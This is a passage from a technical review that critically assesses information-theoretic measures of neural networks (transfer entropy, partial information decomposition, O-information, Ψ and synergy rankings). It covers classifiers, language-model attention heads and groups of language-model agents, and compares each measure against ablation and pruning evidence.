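*Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks* (Hintze and Adami, 2023) avoided the problem of time by following information from a classifier's input to its output. Relay information is the information shared by the correct label, the network's answer and a chosen set of hidden units, given the states of the remaining hidden units. If two units carry exactly the same information, neither has any relay information alone, because the other already provides that information. Removing either one alone should make no difference to the answer.

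They needed a network whose workings they already knew, so they trained ten networks with two hidden units each, one to recognize each digit, and joined them into a classifier with 20 hidden units. They also trained an ordinary network with 20 hidden units on all ten digits.

Twenty units form more than a million possible sets. Instead of checking them all, the researchers started with the full set and repeatedly removed the unit whose loss reduced relay information least. This search took about 30 seconds instead of 24 hours, and fewer than 0.9% of sets contained more information than the set of the same size that the search found. In the joined network, the search picked out the pair of units responsible for each digit. In the ordinary network, the information was spread over many units, and units that relayed information were often not essential, which suggests that others carried the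 same information.

Hintze and Adami then set groups of hidden units to zero and measured the damage. Silencing a larger group would do more damage regardless of what the group carried, so they included group size in the analysis. Relay information explained at least 75% of the variation in damage for each digit in the joined network and at least 45% in the ordinary one, and it was a much better predictor than group size. This is the best evidence that a measure of information flow predicts what happens when someone disables part of a classifier. However, the comparison doesn't include weight norm or gradient-based importance, and the networks were tiny. Hintze and Adami estimate that their faster search would take about a day for 1,000 hidden units.

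### Setting the units directly

Neuroscientists use TE because they usually have to infer influence from recordings. But an engineer can read every connection in an artificial network and set any unit to any value. With XOR, for example, the engineer can hold the second input at 0, change the first from 0 to 1 and see the output change. These two runs reveal a connection that TE would miss in a recording of any length. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami used the gates and the full table of states, not recordings, to find out which connections were real.

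Lin, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *MLP Can Be A Good Transformer Learner*, use the name "transfer entropy" for a measure of the effect of an intervention. To choose which attention layers to remove from an image transformer, they switched off one layer at a time, measured how much the entropy of the final output changed, and removed the layer with the smallest effect. They estimated entropy from the spread of the activations, without using a time series. After further training, the network lost no accuracy with 5 of its 12 attention layers removed. Removing 6 lowered accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, compared with 7 points when they chose the layers at random. The natural baseline for the entropy score would be the change in loss, which can also be measured directly when a layer is switched off.

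A score based on observation can be worse than random choice at finding the units that affect a network's output. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) describes a transformer trained on gene activity in cells. The researchers ranked its 324 attention heads by how well their attention matched known links between genes. Disrupting the attention of the top-ranked heads had no effect on the model's predictions, while removing 20 random heads caused a small but statistically significant drop in performance. The score was not TE, but a map of TE between heads would also need to be checked by disrupting the heads it ranks highly.

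Interventions can also go wrong. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes an easy coding mistake. A transformer mixes the outputs of all the heads in a layer before passing them on, so setting part of the mixed output to zero doesn't remove one particular head. The study recommends testing on new data and comparing each head with random heads and with others in the same layer. It also advises against using tasks on which the model already does so badly that an ablation could hardly make it worse.

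No published study appears to have tested TE between the internal units of a language model against ablation. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) instead relates TE theoretically to next-token prediction. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) uses a language model to estimate how much one person's posts influence another's. It measures how much worse the model predicts the second person's reply when the first person's posts are hidden. This doesn't show which of the model's units influence which.

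Researchers have also used methods other than transfer entropy to study influence within and between language models. *Transformer Connectomics* (2026) maps attention heads by the strength of their connections and the correlation between their activity, and reports that the map recovers previously known circuits. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) studies debates between language models by deleting one model's messages, blocking the other's attention to them, or copying an internal state from one model into the other. Between different models, copying the state reproduced at most about 11% of the written message's effect.

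## Synergy and redundancy in small networks

Transfer entropy misses the connections to an XOR gate because it measures one source at a time. Partial information decomposition (PID), which Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced in 2010, splits the information that several sources together carry about a target into redundancy, synergy and unique information (which only one of the sources carries). In a trained network, the sources might be the neurons in one layer, and the target might be the label of an image. High redundancy would then suggest that the network can lose some neurons and still classify images well, and high synergy that it can't.

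### Choosing a redundancy function

For two sources X₁ and X₂ and a target Y, the parts must satisfy three equations:

I(X₁;Y) = redundancy + unique₁

I(X₂;Y) = redundancy + unique₂

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = redundancy + unique₁ + unique₂ + synergy

Ordinary information theory supplies the quantities on the left, but the right side has four unknowns. Researchers therefore choose a formula for one of them, usually redundancy, and get the other three by subtraction.

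Minimum mutual information, a common measure of redundancy, takes the smaller of I(X₁;Y) and I(X₂;Y). For an AND gate both are 0.31 bits, so neither input has any unique information, and the remaining 0.50 of the total 0.81 bits is synergy.

Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, used a different function, called shared exclusions. It imagines an observer who learns only that at least one of the inputs has its actual value:

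redundancy = average of log₂ [ p(y | X₁ = x₁ or X₂ = x₂) / p(y) ]

Suppose the inputs to an AND gate are 0 and 1, so the output is 0. The observer learns that the first input is 0 or the second is 1, which leaves three of the four possible input pairs. Two of those three give an output of 0, so the probability of the correct output drops from 3/4 to 2/3, and this case contributes −0.17 bits. The average over all four cases is 0.12 bits.

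| Target | Redundancy function | Redundancy (bits) | Unique to each input (bits) | Synergy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Minimum mutual information | 0.31 | 0 | 0.50 |
| AND | Shared exclusions | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| XOR | Minimum mutual information | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| XOR | Shared exclusions | −0.58 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| A copy of both inputs | Minimum mutual information | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A copy of both inputs | Shared exclusions | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

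Both functions satisfy the three equations in every row, but both also give awkward results. Shared exclusions gives XOR a negative redundancy, which defenders of such functions interpret as misinformation. Minimum mutual information gives 1 bit of redundancy when the target is a copy of two coin flips, even though the flips are independent. This happens because it compares only the amounts of information, not what the information is about.

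Williams and Beer's original function has the same problem with the copied coin flips. In *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) describe how this objection led other researchers to propose replacements, and count at least 19 approaches so far, with no consensus on which is best.

### Why the properties conflict

Better mathematics is unlikely to produce a function that satisfies everyone. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, prove that no decomposition can have all three of these properties:

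- No part is negative.
- Redundancy about a pair of targets equals redundancy about one of them plus redundancy about the other once the first is known.
- Relabelling the values of a variable changes nothing.

Earlier impossibility results relied on assumptions specific to PID, which a critic could reject. These three properties directly extend properties of ordinary mutual information.

The conflict arises, for example, when A and B are independent coin flips and the target is the pair (A, A XOR B).

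1. Take A first. Source B carries no information about A, so the sources share 0 bits. Once A is known, source A adds nothing about the XOR, so they again share 0 bits. The total is 0.
2. Take the XOR first. Neither source alone carries any information about it, so they share 0 bits. Once the XOR is known, either source determines A, so they share 1 bit. The total is 1.

The redundancy is 0 bits with the pair in one order and 1 bit in the other, though the order shouldn't matter. In *On the Structure of Information*, Gottwald and Braun (2024) trace disagreements between PID methods to a related assumption, that a source's unique information is the same whether one measures it before or after observing the other source. They instead let unique information depend on the order of observation.

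A separate obstacle is how quickly the number of parts grows with the number of sources. Two sources have 4 parts, three have 18, four have 166, five have 7,579 and six have more than 7.8 million. Ordinary mutual information gives only 31 equations for five sources and 63 for six. Ehrlich and colleagues found a full decomposition impractical beyond five neurons.

### Measures for larger systems

O-information, which Fernando Rosas and colleagues introduced in 2019, avoids both the choice of function and the explosion of parts. Researchers have since used it to look for signs of grokking. For n variables,

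O-information = (n − 2) H(all variables) + Σ [H(Xᵢ) − H(all variables except Xᵢ)]

Three copies of one coin flip score +1 bit, while two coin flips and their XOR score −1 bit. Together, the two groups score 0, the same as six unrelated coin flips, so a system with a score near zero may still contain a lot of both redundancy and synergy.

Small samples also distort O-information, because estimating entropy by counting frequencies gives values that are too low on average, especially for large groups of units, which have many joint states. Ten independent on/off units have a true O-information of 0, but estimates from 10,000 samples would average about −0.22 bits, and a negative value is normally read as synergy. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) recommends O-information as a practical summary but notes that its estimates can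 be biased.

Integrated information decomposition extends PID to change over time. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021), in *Greater than the parts*, explain it for two units. The past of the pair can carry information in four ways (redundantly, uniquely in either unit, or synergistically), and so can its future:

I(pair now; pair later) = sum of the 4 × 4 = 16 parts, one for each combination of past and future

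Only nine ordinary mutual informations constrain these 16 parts, so the result again depends on a redundancy function. Minimum mutual information can give badly wrong results. If two units each hold their own random bit indefinitely and never interact, it gives 2 bits of synergy that persists from past to future, which is all the information the pair carries. Some other parts are positive and some negative, and they cancel. Later studies of attention heads in language models use the same method with minimum mutual information. Riedl and Rosas describe this function as the standard choice for normally distributed variables but warn that it may not suit others.

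Ψ asks whether a summary V of the whole system predicts its own future better than the single parts Xₖ do:

Ψ = I(V now; V later) − Σ I(Xₖ now; V later)

For example, two on/off units might change at random, except that they stay equal if they start equal and stay different if they start different. If V records whether the units are equal, its current value predicts its future value perfectly, but neither unit alone helps predict it. With random starting states, Ψ is 1 bit. Mediano and colleagues treat a positive Ψ as sufficient evidence of emergence, which they define as predictive information that the parts lack individually. Calculating Ψ doesn't require a redundancy function.

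A negative Ψ doesn't rule out emergence, because redundancy lowers the score. If three added units all hold the same new random bit, and V includes that bit, V carries 2 bits about its future. Each added unit also carries 1 bit about V's future, so Ψ is 2 − 3 = −1, even though the relationship between the original two units hasn't changed.

Sampling error also lowers Ψ, because each part adds a small overestimate to the subtracted sum. With 100 unrelated on/off parts and 1,000 samples, Ψ would average about −0.07 bits. Riedl and Rosas note that researchers often correct for this by comparing Ψ with its value on shuffled data. Papadopoulos and Psannis showed with learning agents that ordinary shuffling can fail when the data drift over time, so this correction needs care during training.

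Ψ also depends on the choice of parts. If someone describes the original two units as A and A XOR B, one of the parts predicts V perfectly and Ψ falls from 1 to 0. Mediano and colleagues consider this reasonable because their theory concerns the relation between a whole and its parts. For a neural network, the result therefore depends on treating single neurons as the natural parts.

### Generative models: redundancy first, specialization later

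Tax, Mediano and Shanahan (2017), in *The Partial Information Decomposition of Generative Neural Network Models*, tracked hidden neurons in networks that learn to generate data resembling their training examples. In a short first phase of training, the neurons learned redundant information about the target. In the second phase, they specialized, and each acquired more unique information.

This finding describes how learning proceeds, so it is evidence on the first of the five rungs, but it doesn't predict which networks will generate better data. Correlations between neurons might well have shown the same shift, since neurons that specialize usually become less alike. Ehrlich and colleagues also criticize the study's use of pairs. Information that seems to require two particular neurons may be available from a third, and information that requires three neurons doesn't show up in any pair.

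### How many neurons does the label require?

Ehrlich and colleagues avoided pairs by building classifiers with layers of only five neurons. They also restricted each neuron to eight activation levels, in training as well as in analysis, so that the mutual information was finite and real. They then calculated "representational complexity":

C = Σ (information in each part × smallest number of neurons that provides it) / total information about the label

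C is 1 if single neurons provide all the information, and equals the number of neurons in the layer if no information is available without all of them. In the examples, C can be compared with a simpler count, the number of neurons an observer needs to identify the label every time.

| How the neurons represent the label | C | Neurons needed to name it every time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 labels, one neuron for each | 1 | 3 |
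| 4 labels as two binary digits, each on two neurons | 1.21 | 2 |
| 16 labels as four binary digits, each on one neuron | 1.67 | 4 |
| 16 labels, one neuron for each | 1 | 15 |
| XOR of two neurons with eight levels | 1.89 | 2 |
| Parity of three neurons with eight levels | 2.83 | 3 |

C is a poor guide to how many neurons a decoder would need, because the two counts often differ. For example, with 16 labels and one neuron for each, C takes its lowest possible value because the one active neuron identifies the label. But an observer who doesn't know in advance which neuron will be active may have to check 15 of them.

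In 20 classifiers that averaged 95.1% test accuracy on handwritten digits, C fell during training and was lower in later layers. C also fell to close to 1 in ten larger networks trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, which averaged 68.9% test accuracy. Ehrlich and colleagues did not test whether networks with lower C generalized better.

Two simpler measures gave different results. The first, based on work by Kyle Reing and colleagues, is the average amount of information a random group of neurons gains when one more neuron is added. It fell only early in training. The second, local intrinsic dimension, is an estimate of how many numbers are needed to describe the activations around each data point. It rose at first, then fell over training. Neither measure put the layers in a consistent order. Ehrlich and colleagues consider the ordering by C more intuitive, but without a link to performance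 there is no independent way to tell which measure is more useful.

Part of the fall in C might also come from the neurons using fewer of their eight levels. They were tanh units, whose activations often move towards the two ends of their range during training. The XOR of two neurons scores 1.89 with eight levels but only 1.42 with two, based on the parts in the earlier table. C could therefore fall even if single neurons became no more informative.

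The most suggestive result came from digit classifiers trained on randomly shuffled labels, which they could fit only by memorizing. C peaked at around epoch 200 as training accuracy rose, then fell on the training images but stayed much higher on test images. The ordinary classifiers had a smaller gap in the same direction late in training. Such a gap could be a sign of memorization, but calculating it requires labelled test images, which can be used to measure test accuracy directly.

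For wider layers, Ehrlich and colleagues combined neurons into groups and treated each group as a single source. The true C lies between the grouped value and d times that value, where d is the number of neurons in each group. If a layer of 100 neurons were split into five groups of 20, the upper bound would be 20 times the lower. The researchers also chose five neurons at random from a layer of ten, but the results varied considerably and do not bound the true C.

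### Removing synergistic neurons

In *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2024) used synergy to choose which neurons to disable. They trained small networks, with two hidden layers of ten neurons each, either to copy the first of two binary inputs or to compute their XOR. They averaged each neuron's synergy with every other neuron in its layer, using the next layer as the target. They then disabled neurons one at a time without retraining, starting with either the most or the least synergistic.

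Removing the most synergistic neurons did more damage, especially on XOR. Proca and colleagues computed synergy in the intact networks, so it predicted which removals would do more damage. The result also held in networks with layers of 20 neurons, a check added in the journal version of the 2022 preprint. This is the best evidence in these three studies that synergy predicts anything about performance, and it reaches the fifth rung.

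Proca and colleagues mainly compare neurons with high and low synergy. They don't compare synergy with activation size, gradient-based importance or the information each neuron carries alone. Their networks used ReLU units, which can end up producing zero for every input. Such a neuron has no synergy with any other, and removing it changes nothing. Inactive neurons among the least synergistic might therefore explain some of the difference between removing high-synergy and low-synergy neurons. Checking whether each neuron ever becomes active would identify them.

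Synergy may also be the wrong name for what these neurons had. Proca and colleagues used minimum mutual information and confirmed the results with Williams and Beer's original function. But both functions give 1 bit of synergy when two neurons carry separate, independent bits to the next layer. A neuron could therefore rank as highly synergistic because it carries information that its neighbours lack, which is closer to the everyday meaning of "unique". Agreement between the two functions can't rule this out.

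### Dropout and resistance to damage

Proca and colleagues also trained networks with dropout rates from 0 to 50%. Dropout switches off random neurons at each training step so that the network can't rely on any one of them. It increased redundancy in the hidden layers on both tasks, and networks trained with it could lose more neurons before their performance dropped. On the copying task, they could lose over half their neurons, even when the most synergistic were removed first. On XOR, removing the most synergistic neurons still caused a rapid decline.

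The dropout rate already predicts which networks will be more robust, and it can be looked up without any calculation. Redundancy plausibly protects a network by providing backup copies, which help only if they survive the damage. To show that measuring redundancy improves the prediction, researchers would need to compare networks trained at the same dropout rate and check whether the more redundant ones withstand damage better.

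### Learning several tasks

In a second set of experiments, agents in a simulated 3D world had to move forwards or backwards to find a reward. Walls and cardboard boxes around them represented binary inputs, and the XOR of the inputs gave the correct direction. Synergy rose when agents that had learned the task with two inputs then trained with three. It didn't change significantly when the researchers kept two inputs and moved the reward further away.

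Synergy here followed the demands of the task more closely than how well the agents performed it. Synergy increased in the three-input version, although the agents never fully mastered it. It did not increase at the longer distances, which they did master. The number of inputs an agent must combine gives the same ordering and is known before training begins.

The last experiments used recurrent networks with ten hidden neurons. Each network learned two decision tasks in which it had to report the stronger of two signals. In some pairs of tasks, the relevant signals came through the same input channels, and in others through different ones. Proca and colleagues either trained a network on one task and then the other, or mixed the two tasks throughout training.

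When the tasks used different channels, mixed training produced higher accuracy and synergy than training on the tasks in sequence, which made networks partly forget the first task. When the tasks used the same channels, the order of training made little difference to accuracy or synergy. Proca and colleagues report that synergy correlates strongly with performance when the channels differ, and conclude that it supports the flexible use of several sources of information.

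Much of that correlation could come from the training schedule, which changed accuracy and synergy together. The schedule alone would be enough to tell the more accurate networks from the less accurate ones. A stronger test would be whether, among networks trained on the same tasks with the same schedule, those with more synergy also forget less.

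## Synergy in language models and in groups of them

Several of the researchers who removed synergistic neurons from small networks have since tried a similar experiment on language models. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) report that the middle layers of these models form a "synergistic core", and that damaging it does more harm than damaging other parts. The term comes from neuroscience, where Andrea Luppi and colleagues found in 2022 that synergy in the human brain is highest in regions linked to complex thought, while redundancy dominates in regions that handle the senses and movement. The language-model study is the strongest recent case for synergy as a guide to large networks, because it covers several model families and includes both damage and training experiments.

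### From attention heads to a ranking

A language model writes one token at a time, which supplies the time steps that image classifiers lack. The method works as follows:

1. Give the model 60 short prompts, ten in each of six categories that range from correcting grammar to writing an empathetic dialogue.
2. Let it generate 100 tokens for each prompt. At every token, record the length of each attention head's output vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries).
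3. For every pair of heads, use integrated information decomposition to split the information that their lengths at one token carry about their lengths at the next. Keep two of the 16 parts: synergy that remains synergy, and redundancy that remains redundancy.
4. Average each quantity over the prompts and over all pairs that include a given head.
5. Rank the heads by synergy, rank them again by redundancy, and subtract one rank from the other.

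Middle layers had the highest ranks in models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, and early and late layers had the lowest. The same pattern appeared in DeepSeek V2 Lite, where the researchers analysed experts (blocks of the network, only some of which run for any given token) instead of heads. In Pythia-1B, which has published snapshots from its training, the pattern was absent from the earliest snapshots and emerged gradually, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it.

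The published curves show where synergy is relatively high in each model, but not how much higher it is there, because Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues rescaled each curve to run from 0 to 1. Ranking the heads doesn't show the size of the difference either, since every network has a highest-ranked head even if its heads barely differ.

### Heads can score highly without interacting

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the length of a head's output is a crude summary, since it leaves out the direction. A more serious problem is that minimum mutual information can find synergy between heads that never interact, as it did for two units that each held their own random bit. Suppose each head's output is either long or short, half the time each. Three kinds of pair then get these scores:

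| Pair of heads | Synergy (bits) | Redundancy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, and each keeps its own state from one token to the next 90% of the time | 1.06 | 0 |
| Always in the same state, which they keep 90% of the time | 0 | 0.53 |
| Each changes at random, but whether they match stays the same 90% of the time | 0.53 | 0 |

The first pair scores twice as high as the third, although only the third carries information about its future that neither head carries alone. A head could therefore rank as synergistic simply because its output length changes slowly and independently of the other heads. Losing such a head might well do unusual damage, but this would be because no other head duplicates it rather than because of synergy.

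This explanation could be tested with two ordinary correlations, one between a head's output lengths at successive tokens and the other between its output length and those of other heads. If these correlations predict the damage as well as the synergy rank does, the decomposition adds nothing to the prediction.

It is unclear which redundancy function the study used. Its methods section names Williams and Beer's original function, but Riedl and Rosas describe it as minimum mutual information, and Rosas co-authored both papers. The values in the table are the same either way. Pedro Mediano, another co-author of the study, has since proposed an alternative based on the geometry of probability distributions. In *An information-geometric formulation of distributed computation*, Liardi, Blackburne and Mediano (2026) write that existing decompositions "remain underdetermined", with many competing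 measures. They apply their version to chaotic systems, mammal brains and financial markets, but not to language models.

### Damage and retraining

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues switched off attention heads in order from most to least synergistic, and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities differed from those of the intact model. The altered and intact models read the same text, so early differences in wording couldn't build up. The probabilities changed more than when the researchers switched off heads in random order. This held in all four models tested, including DeepSeek, where they switched off experts instead of heads.

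They also tested the models on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, because a model's output can change without a loss of ability. They added random noise to the weights of the 25% most synergistic heads, the most redundant heads or a random selection. Accuracy fell most with noise in the synergistic heads and least with noise in the redundant ones.

In the last experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, but updated only half of its heads. When they used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, training the synergistic half gave higher MATH accuracy than training a random half (Hedges' g about 1.4) or the redundant half (about 5.0). Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread among runs, with a correction for small samples, so a small difference in accuracy can give a large value if the runs are very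 consistent.

Each group had only five runs, so a g of 1.4 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04 in a standard t-test. The advantage over random heads is therefore much less secure than the advantage over redundant ones. The researchers also reported each run's best result from six evaluations late in training, which raises scores in all three groups but raises them most where they fluctuate most.

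With supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions, the groups did not differ significantly. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning encourages memorization, which can happen anywhere in the network, whereas reinforcement learning encourages generalization. But the two experiments also used different training data, so they would need to be repeated on the same problems to isolate the effect of the training method.

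### Synergy or depth?

These experiments reach the fifth rung of evidence, because the researchers used the measure to choose what to change and the model changed in the expected direction. They don't show that synergy was the right basis for the choice. A head's rank largely follows its depth, so the "synergistic heads" are mostly in middle layers and the "redundant heads" are mostly near the input or output. The random selection comes from all layers, so it doesn't control for depth.

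The effect of removing heads also depends on how concentrated they are in particular layers. Suppose a model has 24 layers with equal numbers of heads, and the most synergistic 25% of heads all lie in the middle 12 layers. Removing them takes away, on average, half the heads in each of those layers. Random removal takes about a quarter of the heads from every layer, which leaves more heads in each affected layer to compensate.

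Three comparisons would help to separate synergy from these alternatives:

- Remove random heads, but take the same number from each layer as the synergy ranking does.
- Remove the heads with the largest average output. The researchers had already recorded these lengths, so this ranking would cost almost nothing.
- Remove the heads with the highest gradient-based importance.

The training experiment needs similar comparisons, starting with a run that updates only the heads in the middle half of the layers.

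Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) came closest to replicating this result in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*. They applied the same measure to Qwen3-8B as it solved school mathematics problems, and again found the most synergistic heads in middle layers. In Gemma3-12B, removing synergistic heads reduced accuracy most, random heads less and redundant heads least. This makes the basic pattern more credible, but, as in the earlier study, the random heads did not come from matching layers. When they analysed only the feed-forward part of each layer, instead of the attention heads, synergy rose more gradually with depth.

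Zhang and colleagues provide separate evidence that middle layers do something distinctive. They gave the model word patterns such as "cat dog dog cat" and the same patterns in a different vocabulary. A simple classifier trained to recognize the pattern in one vocabulary transferred best to the other when it used what the middle layers added. This is a good reason, even without measuring synergy, to expect that removing middle-layer heads would damage the model.

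*A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) also found a peak in the middle layers, using a score that rises when heads share information, whereas redundancy lowers the synergy rank. The score is based on which position in the text each head attends to most. It equals the head's entropy plus half the sum of its mutual information with the other heads in its layer. In TinyLlama, which has 22 layers, the highest scores were in layers 8 to 16.

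Bouchaffra removed the lowest-scoring 20% of attention heads from each layer of GPT-2. Perplexity (lower is better) rose from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38.0 after random removal. If the random removals also took the same number of heads from each layer, depth can't explain that difference. The synergy studies need to control for depth in this way.

However, the number of examples limits Bouchaffra's entropy estimates. Nearly all pairs of heads in BERT's first layer had a mutual information of about 6.215, the natural logarithm of 500, the number of examples. The estimate reaches this ceiling whenever every example produces a different record for each head, even if the heads are unrelated. Bouchaffra's conclusion that groups of three heads are redundant relies on the same kind of estimate. A score with this flaw still beat random removal at the 20% level, which suggests that random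 removal is a weak baseline.

One result suggests that synergy could beat the usual baselines. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) examines ten GPT-2 attention heads on a task in which the model must complete "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It measures synergy from the effects of intervening on all 1,024 combinations of the heads. Three heads had almost no effect when patched one at a time but contributed substantially in pairs, so any method that tests one head at a time would underrate them.

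This synergy differs from the kind in the ranking because it is measured through interventions, so two heads that merely vary independently don't qualify. The computation required also grows quickly, since 20 heads have more than a million combinations. It would be useful to test next whether the observational ranking, which takes less computation, identifies the same pairs.

### Why pruning studies call the middle layers dispensable

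Engineers who want smaller models have often found that they can remove middle layers. According to *Void in Language Models* (2025), one method, ShortGPT, compares each layer's input with its output and treats the layer as unimportant if the two are similar. *The Structural Scalpel* (2025) reports that a different method removed mostly middle-to-late layers when it cut a quarter of the layers from three Llama models.

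Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues reply that those studies may have used tasks that require little integration of information. On this view, a model can do without its middle layers on easy tasks but needs them for mathematics.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, support part of this reply. They removed seven or nine layers from models with about 8 billion weights, and found that which layers looked dispensable depended on the task. When they tried to preserve the prediction of ordinary text, they mostly removed a block of middle-to-late layers. When they tried to preserve answers to common-sense questions, the removed layers were more scattered. In Llama 3.1, removing seven layers by the first method raised perplexity on web text from 8.4 to 16.7, and removing seven by the second raised it to 110.9.

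That doesn't show that the harder tasks need synergy. In *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) report that similar layers cluster together in some architectures and are spread across the network in others, so a single rule about middle layers is less likely to hold.

The reply also fits poorly with the first ablation experiment, in which removing synergistic heads changed the outputs more than removing random heads did. Many of the prompts in that experiment were simple, such as "Why do people wear sunglasses?" and a request to correct "He go to school every day." If the core matters mainly for integration, removing it should do less damage on such prompts than on demanding ones. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues sorted their six prompt categories by complexity, so they could test this, but they report results only for all the prompts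 combined.

The two sets of findings may also be compatible for a reason unrelated to synergy. Pruning studies search for the layers whose removal does the least harm, and a few such layers can exist even if middle-layer heads are important on average.

### Groups of language-model agents

Synergy could also arise between models. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) studied groups of ten agents playing a guessing game. Each agent names a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins when the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see one another's guesses and don't know the size of the group. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

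Identical agents usually fail. If all ten guess 9, the total is 90, and if all ten guess 10, it is 100, so identical guesses cannot add up to 94. Some agents have to guess higher than others, but they have no way to agree on which ones.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The first gave only the rules and basic advice on strategy. The second also gave each agent a personality and background, and the third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. The success rate did not differ significantly between the prompts.

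Riedl then tested whether synergy and redundancy predicted which groups would succeed. Groups that fail play longer, which gives them more time to develop complicated patterns, so Riedl measured both over only the first ten rounds. About 23% of groups finished too early to be measured, and Riedl reweighted the rest to compensate.

Neither quantity predicted success on its own, but their interaction did (β = 0.24, p = 0.014). Each one-unit increase in redundancy multiplied the odds ratio for synergy by about 1.27, and vice versa. Riedl interprets this to mean that a group needs redundancy to work toward the same goal and synergy to divide up the work. This is plausible for a game in which agents must share a goal but make different guesses. But the interaction is a correlation in the data used to find it, so it reaches only the second rung. Riedl controlled for the difficulty of the target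 number but didn't report how much the interaction improved predictions for new groups.

The evidence about the prompts is less consistent. Riedl estimated that the third prompt improved success indirectly by raising synergy, but the result narrowly missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.053). In the main test, of synergy between pairs of agents, only 18% of groups with that prompt had significant synergy, compared with 37% with the plain prompt and 44% with personalities alone. In a stricter test, which sorted guesses into three bins and subtracted the behaviour of agents that search independently, synergy was significant only with the third prompt. So which prompt seems to produce the most synergy depends on the baseline and the number of bins.

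Riedl also ran 100 groups with each prompt on four other models. The last column shows the result of a combined test of whether Ψ, the emergence criterion, was higher than in shuffled data.

| Model | Success: plain / personality / thinking about others | p-value for Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% / 14% / 5.5% | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% / 59% / 61% | 0.015 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% / 75% / 71% | 0.662 |
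| Qwen3 235B | 51% / 71% / 58% | 0.0002 |

Gemini's groups succeeded most often but showed no significant emergence on this test, though they did on another version with two of the three prompts. P-values don't measure the strength of an effect, so these figures can't rank the models by emergence. But knowing which model a group uses is enough to clearly separate the weakest groups from the rest, without any calculation.

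When the feedback seemed contradictory, for example when 8 had been too low and 9 too high, Qwen3 agents often got stuck in endless reasoning instead of concluding that the other agents' guesses had changed. This was the most useful finding about failure, and it came from reading what the agents wrote. Riedl made the agents more reliable by adding a line to the prompt that told them to repeat their last guess if they reconsidered it more than once.

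### The proposal to make decomposition the standard

Riedl and Rosas draw on both lines of work to propose that a system's behaviour should count as emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. Researchers often call a system emergent or synergistic when it does better than its parts, without saying what would count against the claim. Under this rule, partial information decomposition (PID) would provide a common vocabulary for attention heads, groups of agents, and people working with AI.

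They answer four objections:

- *Simpler measures are enough.* They don't want to replace simpler measures, but argue that mutual information alone mixes up synergy and redundancy. PID makes clear what a simpler test has captured.
- *O-information would work as well.* They accept it as a practical summary, and say that its results still need the concepts of synergy and redundancy to make sense.
- *Other theories already cover interactions among many parts.* These can show that an interaction exists or how it is arranged, they reply, but not what type of information it carries about a target.
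- *Heads, agents and human teams are different things.* They agree that the mechanisms differ, and say that the success or failure of shared predictions will decide whether the comparison is more than an analogy.

These are reasonable answers to how researchers should define "emergence", but they don't address whether synergy predicts behaviour better than a quantity that is easier to compute. Riedl and Rosas set out five successive levels of evidence: detecting synergy, locating it, identifying its causal role, controlling it and predicting with it. For the synergistic core, they list experimental results on the first four levels and only conjectures on the last.

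Researchers who share a vocabulary can also get different amounts of synergy for the same system, depending on the function they use. In their worked example, an AND gate has 0.31 bits of synergy under a function based on what one can reveal about the inputs jointly while keeping each one private. It has 0.50 bits under minimum mutual information, which they say both the language-model study and the agent study used. They advise researchers to report results from at least two functions and to check that their methods give the right answers on simple gates.

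Their conjectures do come with conditions that would prove them wrong. One concerns grokking, and the other four have yet to face the tests that Riedl and Rosas set out:

| Conjecture | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Models fail on tasks whose answers depend on several facts taken together, even when people find them easy | Accuracy is unrelated to a task's synergy once human-rated difficulty is taken into account |
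| Step-by-step reasoning spreads the work of integration over many tokens | A reasoning model has as much synergy per token as an ordinary one, or more |
| Splitting a request over several messages hurts most when the task is synergistic | The loss of accuracy is unrelated to the task's synergy |
| Text about what other people believe activates the synergistic core | Synergy in the core doesn't change with such text |

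The first and third would be the most valuable, because they predict failures before anyone runs the model. Riedl and Rosas illustrate the first with the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, which some models get wrong. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there.

Testing this conjecture requires a synergy score for each task, which means deciding what the separate facts are and how often each combination of them occurs. The score can also mislead, because minimum mutual information gives 1 bit of synergy both to computing the XOR of two coin flips and to repeating the two flips, which requires no integration. Riedl and Rosas recommend dividing by the entropy of the target when comparing conditions, which would reduce the score for repetition to half that of XOR. A task that a model can do one piece at a time would still look moderately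 synergistic.

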